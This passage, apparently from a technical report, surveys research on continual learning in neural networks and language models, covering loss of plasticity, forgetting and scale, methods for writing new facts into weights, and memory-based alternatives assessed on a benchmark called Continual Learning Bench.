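A network can also become worse at learning new things, which is a problem even when forgetting doesn't matter. The main evidence for this loss of plasticity comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. The team paired 1,000 categories of photographs to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images, going through the set 250 times, and then tested it on 200 others. The network kept its weights from one task to the next, except in the output layer, which the team reset.

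The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score on new tasks meant the network was learning less well. It scored up to 88 percent on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear model (one with no hidden layers) or worse, depending on the learning rate.

In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. It kept training on all the earlier images, so forgetting could not explain a decline. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images, but after 40 kinds it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower. The performance of a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps the ant failed at every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed.

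Networks lose the ability to learn partly because some of their units go dormant. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's incoming weights drift so far that its input is negative for every example, its output is always zero. The gradient for those weights is then also zero, so gradient descent cannot reactivate the unit. When Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled differently, up to a quarter of its units went dormant. With Adam, a very widely used variant of gradient descent, about 60 percent did. The weights also grew, which tends to slow learning, and the outputs of the remaining units became more redundant.

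Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training. It keeps a running score u for each hidden unit:

u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ |w_out|,

where h is the unit's output and w_out are its outgoing weights. A unit with a low score contributes little to the next layer. Every so often, the method gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the replacement does not immediately disturb the network's answers. It then protects the new unit for a while, since a unit with no outgoing weights would otherwise be the next to go. In the object-recognition experiment, it replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. Penalising large weights also helped in several experiments. Continual backpropagation does not solve forgetting, however, and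 might sometimes add to it, because a unit that serves only a rare old task can look useless.

Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Two years later, one of them helped run a smaller version at the AI company Zyphra. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, for up to 48 rounds. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

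Learning other languages at first helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it. The decline began straight after the first round for the two smallest models and after the seventh for one with 83 million weights. The team fitted a formula for when it starts:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts a start after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. For a model the size of the larger Olmo 3, it gives roughly 32 trillion, nearly six times that model's pretraining data. That last figure is a guess, since it assumes the formula holds for a model a hundred times larger than any in the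 experiment. The measured effects were also small, with changes of a few percent at most in many of the models.

Dormant units explain less of the loss of plasticity here than in the *Nature* experiments. In one model, more than 95 percent of the units in a single layer went dormant. But the 12-million-weight model, which lost a great deal of plasticity, showed no rise in dormant units after the fifth round. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause. They name continual backpropagation as a possible remedy but did not test it. The three smallest models they tried on a constant mixture of all eight languages also lost plasticity, so the loss does not require abrupt changes of task.

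### The dispute over scale

In May 2026, Lampinen argued that size and pretraining had greatly reduced, but not eliminated, both forgetting and loss of plasticity in language models. He reasoned that if each stage of training destroyed the results of the last, the usual pipeline from pretraining to reinforcement learning would not work. He also cited evidence that gradients from different tasks are closer to orthogonal in wider networks. Orthogonal gradients are the harmless case in the two-weight model.

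For language models, the essay draws on *Why Larger Models Learn More*, a preprint by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) that Lampinen co-wrote. The team pretrained Olmo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights and added a task to the data that required comparing tokens according to a made-up order. In one version, 100 examples appeared every 100 batches. Small models learned a little each time and lost it before the next examples arrived, while larger ones kept enough to build on. The team also measured how closely the gradients from ordinary text aligned with the direction that mattered for the task, with zero meaning orthogonal. The average was 0.10, with wide swings, for a model with 20 million weights, and less than 0.0001 for one with a billion. This is strong evidence that size reduces interference between tasks in a single training run, but it does not show what happens to a task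 that never comes back.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured how real post-training affects earlier knowledge in nearly 30 models. It compared each model with its earlier version question by question, because a model that forgets ten answers and learns ten others has the same average score. It also corrected for lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with higher losses on questions about culture, and it tended to be smaller in larger models.

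The most cited evidence on the other side comes from an older paper, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023). Luo, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOMZ models on five writing tasks in a row, including simplifying text and writing headlines. They measured forgetting as the average percentage fall from a model's starting score. On general knowledge, scores fell by 9.5 percent for the model with 1.1 billion weights and 18.4 percent for the one with 7.1 billion. On reading comprehension, they fell by 18.0 percent for the smaller model and 26.8 percent for the larger one.

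Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models' scores fell further because they started higher, and the reported scores support this. Both tests offer four possible answers per question, so guessing earns about 25 percent. The last column below shows how much of its lead over guessing each model had lost by the end of training.

| Test | Weights | Score before | Score after | Lead over guessing lost |
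|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1.1 billion | 27.2 | 23.8 | all |
| General knowledge | 7.1 billion | 33.1 | 25.6 | 92% |
| Reading comprehension | 1.1 billion | 36.8 | 27.3 | 81% |
| Reading comprehension | 7.1 billion | 48.8 | 33.1 | 66% |

Measured this way, the larger model lost a somewhat smaller share of its knowledge. The smaller model scored barely above chance on general knowledge before fine-tuning, so it had almost none to lose. The study shows that careless fine-tuning can ruin a model with 7 billion weights, but it is poor evidence that size makes forgetting worse.

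*RL's Razor* (2025) measured how much old ability models of several sizes lost when they were trained to a given accuracy on new science questions. Larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was the same at every size. With supervised fine-tuning, all of the models had to lose a substantial amount of old ability to do well on the new task.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how much a model has already learned and how much new training it receives. Marek and colleagues compared small models of the same size, one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and another on 17,000. With self-generated replay, the first learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had little spare capacity, so it got worse at English as it learned Spanish. Among models that had reached the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, though replay made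 a bigger difference than size did. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion, but that forgetting became severe as the fine-tuning data increased.

Lampinen's case is weaker for plasticity than for forgetting. He points out that layer normalisation and weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step, can reduce the loss of plasticity. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models with both, and the models still lost plasticity.

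The success of ordinary training pipelines is also weak evidence that a model could update itself successfully. A pipeline has only a few stages, and experts choose the data for each and check the results. Dohare and colleagues caution that loss of plasticity may not appear over a small number of tasks. The Zyphra experiment ran for up to 384 blocks of training, on models with at most 314 million weights. An assistant that updated itself every night would pass 384 updates in just over a year, although each update would be far smaller than 5 billion tokens.

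## Ways of writing experience into a model's weights

### Writing twenty facts, one after another

Many of an assistant's nightly updates would contain very little, perhaps one correction. The simplest test of self-updating is therefore to teach a model one fact, then another, and check whether it can still use the first. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights.

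The facts were invented, and most of them contradict common knowledge, so the model could not have known them already. In one, an imaginary metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact in turn, the team trained a new low-rank adapter and merged it into the model's weights. After twenty facts, they asked the model new questions about the first nineteen, without including the facts in the input.

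The team compared two kinds of training data. One repeated the same statement of the fact in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, which were rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, consequences of it, or contrasts with the ordinary rule. After twenty writes, the model correctly answered 1 percent of questions about earlier facts when trained on repeated statements and 46 percent when trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

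These scores come from strict marking, which requires the exact conclusion the question asks for. The team also marked leniently, accepting any answer that stated the relevant fact. For example, if asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, a model that replies "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes only the lenient marking, because it states the fact without using it. Immediately after a single write, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones when the write used repeated statements, but only 3 or 4 points higher when it used varied examples.

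Training on the repeated statement for eight times as many steps did not close this gap. Training on 24 differently worded examples cut it from 27.4 points to 5.4, even though the examples only restated the fact or asked for it and never showed it in use. A plausible reason is that a model can reproduce a single sentence by learning its wording, whereas 24 different sentences have little in common except the fact.

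One might expect a fact that the model has learned well to last longer. To find out, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact and then ten more, choosing the type of training data separately for the first fact and for the later ones. This is how often the model still answered strictly correctly about the first fact:

| | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| First fact repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
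| First fact varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The result depended almost entirely on how the team taught the later facts. If the bookkeeper's assistant learned this way, whether it retained her April correction would depend on how it learned other things the following week, even if she had explained the correction thoroughly.

Varied examples may work better partly because they change the weights less. Training on one repeated sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied ones, and the team did not control for this. Forgetting also did not always erase the fact. When the model failed every question about an earlier fact, the fact's original statement typically kept about 69 percent of the log-probability it had gained from training. Most of the wrong answers gave material from a fact written into the weights later. This resembles the lost access that Zheng and colleagues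 found with invented biographies, although this team did not show that the old answers could be recovered.

One remedy, based on the two-weight model, is to make each update orthogonal to the previous ones. O-LoRA does this for adapters. An adapter has two tables, B and A, and the rows of A determine which directions in the input it responds to. O-LoRA penalises overlap between the rows of a new A and those of all earlier ones. In the team's test, the penalty lowered the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it, too small a difference to show that the penalty improved accuracy.

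The overlap was already under 1 percent, so the penalty had little to remove. It may also have targeted the wrong overlap, because two adapters can be orthogonal to each other while the same question activates both. A new adapter leaves an old answer unchanged if the old question is orthogonal to the rows of the new adapter's A matrix.

### Training data that the model writes for itself

In that experiment, another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote the varied examples. SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, uses two nested loops to train a model to write its own examples.

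In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and lists some of its implications. This list is a "self-edit", SE. Fine-tuning on the passage and the list, through an adapter, turns the weights θ into θ′:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE).

The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop is reinforcement learning, and it rewards self-edits that lead to good answers. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five self-edits, and the researchers test all five. They then train the model on the best one for each passage, so that it writes more like that in future. Two rounds were enough to produce the gain reported earlier. The full results, in percent of questions answered correctly, show where it came from:

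| Training data | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage taught the model almost nothing. O'Neill and colleagues found much the same with repeated statements. Training on rewritten versions of the passage helped a lot. Learning how to rewrite added 7.3 points for one passage but 2.8 for 200 passages, so with 200 passages, the more realistic case, most of the benefit came from rewriting of any kind.

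SEAL does nothing to protect old knowledge. When the researchers updated the model on a stream of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. They suggest adding a penalty for forgetting to the reward, but did not try it. The outer loop also takes a lot of computation, because judging each self-edit means fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round of 250 self-edits, covering 50 short passages, takes two or three hours of computation.

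The loop also needs questions with known answers for every passage, and the bookkeeper supplies a correction without them. The researchers propose that the model write its own questions while it can still see the passage, which would solve this problem if the questions were good.

### Changing only a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning limits the damage by changing very few weights at a time. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, developed it at Meta for a model in which a memory layer replaces one of the standard layers in the middle of the network. The memory layer contains a million slots, each with a key and a value, both lists of trainable numbers. For each token, the layer computes a query, finds the 32 slots whose keys match it best, and outputs a weighted average of their values. It does this four times in parallel, so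 a token uses at most 128 slots.

A new fact therefore touches only a small part of the memory, but some of those slots also serve general purposes such as grammar. Fine-tuning all of them still causes forgetting. The method instead picks out slots that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. It scores them with TF-IDF, a formula from document search:

score(i) = [c(i) / Σ c(j)] · log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)].

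c(i) is the number of times the model accesses slot i while processing the new text, and the sum runs over all slots. N is the number of batches in a background sample of ordinary text (1,000 in the main experiments), and n(i) is the number of those batches in which the model uses slot i. The logarithm is about 4.6 for a slot used in only nine of the 1,000 batches, but log(1001/1001) = 0 for a slot used in all of them, so that slot scores zero however often the model uses it on the new text. Training then changes only the values of the top-scoring slots (500 in the experiment with single facts) and leaves every other weight fixed.

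Lin and colleagues taught a model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and measured how far its score fell on Natural Questions, a separate test of general knowledge. When each method had taught the model the new facts equally well, the score fell by 89 percent with full fine-tuning, 71 percent with low-rank adapters and 11 percent with sparse memory fine-tuning. Sparse memory fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when the model learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia articles.

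The 11 percent figure partly depends on the choice of optimiser. The team used plain gradient descent for the sparse method and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the other two, because each method worked best that way. Sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all three used AdamW. Switching the other two methods to plain gradient descent reduced their forgetting, but also reduced how much the model learned.

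It is not clear how many facts the memory can hold. If each fact changed 500 slots of its own, a million slots would run out after 2,000 facts, and later facts would have to share. But many facts need far fewer slots, and 25 were enough for the name of the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp*. Sharing may also be harmless when facts are related. The experiment stopped at 1,000 facts, too few to force much sharing.

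Lin and colleagues concede that retrieval already handles facts well. They hope that sparse updates will eventually help an agent become a better programmer, a skill for which it is harder to say what to look up, but they did not test any skills. Their model was also pretrained with a memory layer, unlike most models. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead adds memory layers to already pretrained models. These models learned new facts quickly with little forgetting, while fully fine-tuned models learned less and became much worse at mathematical reasoning.

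A more extreme option is to leave all the original weights unchanged and learn small edits to the network's internal representations instead, as *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) does. Related tasks share an edit, so a new task can still overwrite an earlier one, but only within that edit.

### Learning from the model's own answers

All these methods restrict which weights change or improve the training text. Another line of research asks how far training moves the model's *answers*. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over possible answers y, it is

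KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log[P(y) / Q(y)],

which is zero if they are the same and grows as they move apart.

*RL's Razor*, by Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal, reports that the divergence between a model's answers before and after fine-tuning predicts the loss of its old abilities. The researchers measured this divergence using only prompts from the new task. It explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in language models.

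The image experiment also shows why reinforcement learning tends to forget less than supervised fine-tuning. A network had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose the image is a 4, and the network gives "4" a probability of 0.4, "8" a probability of 0.1 and "9" a probability of 0.5. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and rewards the correct ones. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between the correct ones, the probability of "4" rises to 0.8 and that of "8" to 0.2. The divergence of the new probabilities from the old is log 2, about 0.69.

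Supervised fine-tuning trains on whatever labels someone supplies. If every even digit is labeled "8", the network has to move all its probability to an answer it had given a low probability, and the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. Both networks get the parity right, but this one has changed much more than it needed to.

The researchers checked that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it is on-policy, meaning that it trains a model on its own outputs. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, it also lowers the probability of wrong answers, but this did not explain the difference. A version that only imitated the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as the full method, while a method that penalised wrong answers from another model caused about as much as supervised fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the small network on labels chosen to minimise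 the divergence, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

In the same experiment, the size of the change in the weights predicted forgetting poorly. Even when the researchers scaled each weight's change by that weight's importance to the old task, as elastic weight consolidation does, the size of the change explained only 58 percent of the variation in forgetting.

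The relationship between divergence and forgetting is looser elsewhere. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Hossen and colleagues' analysis suggests why. They prove that if an old task is scored from 0 to 1, the change in its average score is at most

√(KL / 2),

where KL is the average divergence between the model's complete answers before and after the update, *on the old task's own prompts*. If that divergence is 0.02, for example, the score can fall by at most 0.1. A small divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee, since an update could barely change the new answers and still upset some old ones. The new-task measure is popular because nobody can list every old ability of a language model, let alone test them all.

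Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and often all that is available is an example of a good one. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on-policy from such examples. The same model plays both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question x and an expert's answer c, while the student sees only x. The student writes an answer, and training adjusts its weights θ to reduce

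KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c)),

the divergence of the student's probabilities from the teacher's at each token of that answer. In practice, the reverse order, with the teacher's probabilities first, worked best. The method turns in-context learning into a lasting change, because the student learns to answer as it would have done with the example in front of it.

This method depends on the model being a good teacher once it sees the example. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights solved 42 percent of problems alone and all of them when shown the expert answer. The team read 50 of its explanations and found that in each one the model had reasoned its way to the answer instead of just copying it. The teacher stayed fairly close to the original model, at a divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the expert answers.

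In the main test of new knowledge, the model learned about natural disasters in 2025 from a collection of Wikipedia articles. It got 89 percent of answers fully right after self-distillation, 80 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 9 percent after training directly on the articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, it scored 98 percent after self-distillation and 80 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The team also trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one skill after another. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill as it learned the next, while with supervised fine-tuning, its performance on each skill fell as soon as training on the next one began.

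Self-distillation takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning, because the student has to write answers during training. It also needs a capable model. On the science questions, it scored lower than supervised fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion weights, but 4 points higher with 7 billion and 7 points higher with 14 billion. The student also sometimes copies the teacher's habits, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. The team could not easily use the method to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons first.

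On-policy distillation did less well in O'Neill and colleagues' test with twenty facts. The model correctly answered 27 or 31 percent of questions about earlier facts, depending on the direction of the divergence, compared with 13 percent after distillation on the teacher's answers and 46 percent after supervised fine-tuning on varied examples.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. O'Neill and colleagues used a smaller model and gave their teacher a bare statement of the fact, while Shenfeld and colleagues gave theirs an expert answer. O'Neill and colleagues also made twenty separate updates, each time using the latest version of the model as the teacher, so any damage could pass from one update to the next. There is good evidence that self-distillation works for a few large lessons, but weaker evidence that it works for many small ones, which are mostly what a working assistant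 would get.

### Fast and slow weights

The methods so far separate learning from use. Someone stops the model, trains it and restarts it. Some newer designs have weights that change while the model processes its input.

In Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, three researchers at Google describe a network with two kinds of memory. Attention, the standard mechanism by which a language model relates one token to another, covers only recent text. A second, smaller network stores older material in its own weights, M. As each token x arrives, these weights change according to

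S_t = η_t · S_{t−1} − θ_t · ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t.

The loss ℓ is high when the memory fails to recall what goes with the current token, so its gradient ∇ℓ, which the researchers call "surprise", is large when something unexpected appears. The first term of S carries over some of the surprise from previous tokens, because the text just after a surprising event is often worth remembering even if it isn't surprising itself. The numbers η and θ depend on the token, so the network can drop old surprise when the subject changes. Another term lets old memories decay to make room.

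Titans handled inputs of more than 2 million tokens in tests that required finding a detail in a long text. The results were hard for others to check at first. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, notes that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

Titans is one form of test-time training, which means updating weights on the material that a model is working on. The SEAL paper tests another form on visual puzzles, each with a few solved examples. The program makes extra examples by rotating or flipping the solved ones, fine-tunes an adapter on them, and then attempts the unsolved puzzle. A Llama model with 1 billion weights solved none of the test puzzles when it only had the examples in its input. It succeeded in 20 percent of attempts when it chose its own training settings, and in 72.5 percent after reinforcement learning on those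 choices. But the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that a model of this size could solve with the right settings.

Test-time training changes weights, but it usually isn't continual learning. An adapter trained for one puzzle is of no use for the next. *ATLAS* (2025), a paper on a related design, uses the term "test time memorization" instead because what the model learns typically doesn't carry over to a new context once its memory is cleared. Judged by how long the learning lasts, such a model is doing in-context learning, with the information stored temporarily in its weights.

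Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, try to bridge the gap between this temporary memory and permanent knowledge. They point out that an ordinary language model has only two speeds. Attention responds to every token, and the other weights never change after training. Their alternative is a chain of blocks that update at different rates. A block with period C collects gradients for C tokens and then changes its weights θ by

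θ ← θ − Σ η_t · ∇L(θ; x_t), summed over those C tokens.

Each block of weights stays fixed between updates. One block might update every 512 tokens and the next every 2,048. An ordinary frozen model is the special case of a single block that never updates. Blocks that update more often adapt and forget faster. If one of them loses some knowledge, a slower block may still hold it, and in some versions of the design the faster block can recover it.

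HOPE, the model the team built on this idea, puts such a chain after a modified version of Titans. The modified memory generates its own learning rate and targets for what to store, so it partly controls how it learns.

In the most relevant experiment, a model had to learn Manchu and then Kalamang, an Indonesian language with very few speakers, from material in its input and translate both into English. An ordinary model using in-context learning did reasonably well when it learned each language separately, but when it learned them in sequence, its scores fell almost to the level it had from pretraining alone. HOPE with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the scores the ordinary model got when learning the languages separately. HOPE also beat elastic weight consolidation and in-context learning at sorting customer requests into categories that arrived over time.

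HOPE is also competitive as a general language model at small scale. When all three models had 1.3 billion weights and the same training data, HOPE averaged 58.0 percent on a set of common-sense tests, compared with 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for a standard design. The standard design was still better at recalling details from its input, scoring 67.3 on one such test compared with 41.9 for HOPE.

These results show less forgetting within a stream of text, but not that a lesson lasts for months. In one version of the design, each faster block returns to its starting weights when its context ends, so what it learned is lost unless it has already reached a slower block. Behrouz and colleagues say they have not solved catastrophic forgetting in general. They regard forgetting as a natural result of compression, because a network of limited size has to lose some information to make room for more.

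More recent work has found that the self-modifying part can be unstable. When *VisionHOPE* (September 2026) adapted it to image recognition, unconstrained updates caused trouble, and the method needed a scheme to control the size of each step.

### How large the demonstrations are

All these experiments used small models by current standards.

| Method | Largest language model | Sequence of lessons |
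|---|---|---|
| Adapters merged after each fact | 4 billion weights | 20 facts |
| SEAL | 7 billion | 200 passages, trained together |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts or 1,824 passages |
| Self-distillation | 14 billion for one skill, 7 billion in sequence | 3 skills |
| HOPE | 1.3 billion from scratch, 8 billion adapted | 2 languages, or up to 150 categories |

Titans has also run at 1.3 billion weights, in the comparison with HOPE. *RL's Razor* used language models with 3 billion weights and a robot-control model with 7 billion in its main experiments, and says it is unknown whether the link between divergence and forgetting holds for the largest models. An article in *Transformer* contrasts HOPE's 1.3 billion weights with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, and quotes the roboticist Chris Paxton's comment that HOPE seems "far from use on anything more than toy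 tasks". That is a little harsh, since HOPE's team also adapted a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, but this is still less than a hundredth of the estimate for Gemini.

These methods could work better or worse in larger models. Self-distillation improved with model size, but studies disagree about whether larger models forget less or more. The shortness of the test sequences is more worrying. At one fact a night, twenty facts would cover less than three weeks of updates. A thousand facts would cover almost three years, but the only method tested on a sequence that long learned only facts.

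### Who chooses the lesson

Bing Liu, the textbook author, has a more basic objection. He told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and that its inventors were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He said, correctly, that the idea of combining fast and slow weights was not new. The paper cites work on fast weights by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut from 1987. He added that people still have to feed these systems neatly packaged data and decide carefully which parts should update when. It also becomes hard to tell which learning system made a mistake when several are running at once.

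When an investor asked how far the work went towards continual learning, the lead author, Ali Behrouz, said it might be enough, "but I doubt that". A partial defence is still possible on technical grounds, because some methods now do jobs that developers used to do. HOPE sets some of its own learning rates, SEAL writes its own training text, and sparse memory fine-tuning doesn't need anyone to mark where one task ends and another begins.

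None of these methods finds the lesson to be learned, which is the step Liu cares about most. SEAL's researchers chose the passages and supplied the answer key. Lin and colleagues turned each trivia question into a clean statement and paraphrased it. Self-distillation starts from expert answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work. The bookkeeper's assistant would have to notice the one message containing a rule about April among a day's worth of messages about column widths, missing invoices and lunch.

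## Learning through long contexts and stored notes instead

Once the bookkeeper's assistant has noticed the rule about April, it may not need training. It could save the rule as a note, much as the memory features of Claude and ChatGPT do. Saving a note doesn't change the weights, so new lessons can't damage them. Whether notes can replace changes to the weights depends on what the system stores and whether the model uses it later.

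### Four ways to carry experience forward

The simplest method is to put the full history of earlier tasks, with any feedback, into the context window for each new request. This is in-context learning across many tasks. For example, a correction made on Tuesday is still in the context for a request on Thursday.

Alternatively, the model can keep notes. It updates them after each step, and the program inserts them at the start of the next one. According to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), the main difficulty is that an agent has to choose what to save before it is clear what comes next. Anthropic's agents use a process called "dreaming" to organise stored memories and correct mistakes in them.

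A retrieval system automates more of this. Mem0, for example, extracts short memories from each step and stores them. At the next step, it searches the store and inserts only the most relevant ones into the model's context.

In a system called ACE, the model keeps a playbook of advice about how to work and edits it as it gains experience, adding some entries and dropping others. The bookkeeper's assistant might add "Before totalling a quarter, check when the firm's financial year starts." GEPA, a related method, revises the model's instructions, scores the revisions on sample questions, and keeps the best one.

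### Length, cost and relevance

A full history eventually outgrows the context window, and resending it gets expensive before then. Suppose each exchange adds 2,000 tokens and the program resends the whole history every time. The first N requests contain 2,000 · N(N + 1)/2 tokens in total. A million-token window fills up after 500 exchanges, when the model has processed about 250 million tokens. At the $8 per million input tokens listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that costs about $2,000. The same 500 exchanges would cost $8 if each request contained only its own 2,000 tokens. Discounts for recently processed text lower the cost, but it still grows with the square of N.

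Notes are shorter, but they can interfere with one another. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that external memory only moves the conflict between keeping old knowledge and absorbing new knowledge from the network's weights to the steps where the system searches its notes and builds the input. A system that saves everything picks up new facts quickly, but it also fills its store with duplicates and contradictions. The survey recommends judging a memory by how much it improves results for a fixed amount of computation, and comparing it with a copy that no longer accepts new entries.

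Even a relevant note in the context window does nothing unless the model applies it.

### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues released Continual Learning Bench in June 2026 to measure how much such systems learn from experience. Each of its six tasks is a sequence of related problems that share a hidden structure.

| Task | Sequence | What a system can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 issues | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
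| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those that go silent for long periods |
| Estimating survival from an invented disease | 20 datasets from 5 studies | Which traits predict survival in every study |
| Querying an unfamiliar database | 40 questions | How the tables are organised |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three types of opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | Growth rates for groups of products and cities |

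The disease is invented and the database has obscure column names so that a model can't already know the structure from its training. Otherwise, a stronger model would look like a better learner. Earlier problems must also provide information that helps with later ones. Two or three specialists in the relevant field reviewed each task.

The database contains Amazon product reviews. It stores electronics prices as whole cents and other prices as dollars, and a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of queries used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers what "vrf" means can skip the queries needed to find out.

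A database migration after question 20 adds a column with updated electronics prices but leaves the old column in place. An agent that relies on its earlier knowledge can still query the old column and get a plausible but outdated price, with no error message. The migration also adds the suffix "_legacy" to another table's name and removes some of its rows. The agent has to recognise which parts of its earlier knowledge are out of date.

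To separate learning from existing ability, the benchmark runs each system twice, once with its accumulated history and once with a fresh start on every problem. The gain on problem t is

g_t = r_t(with history) − r_t(without history),

where r is the reward. To compare tasks with different scoring scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (r̄_with − r̄_without) / (r_max − r̄_without).

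Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 22.05 out of 40 on the database questions with its history and 8.20 without it. Its normalised gain was 43.6 percent, because the history added 13.85 of the 31.80 points it had missed without it.

### Full history against notes

The table shows each system's average normalised gain over the six tasks, in percent. The first column comes from the June paper and the second from Asawa and colleagues' leaderboard as of 25 November 2026. The cost is for one run through all six tasks.

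| System | Model | Gain, June | Gain, November | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | $50 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | 15.5 | $8 |
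| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 12.0 | $27 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 8.1 | $13 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | $14 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 3.6 | $15 |

Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the available improvement. The ACE playbook cost the most and produced little learning. Its gain was almost zero in radio signal monitoring, where an agent mainly has to remember which channels it has seen.

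Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems, but their results support a narrower claim. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history in June at the same cost, and slightly better in November. The gain for GPT-5.4 with a notepad doubled between the two dates, so small differences between systems are weak evidence that one is better.

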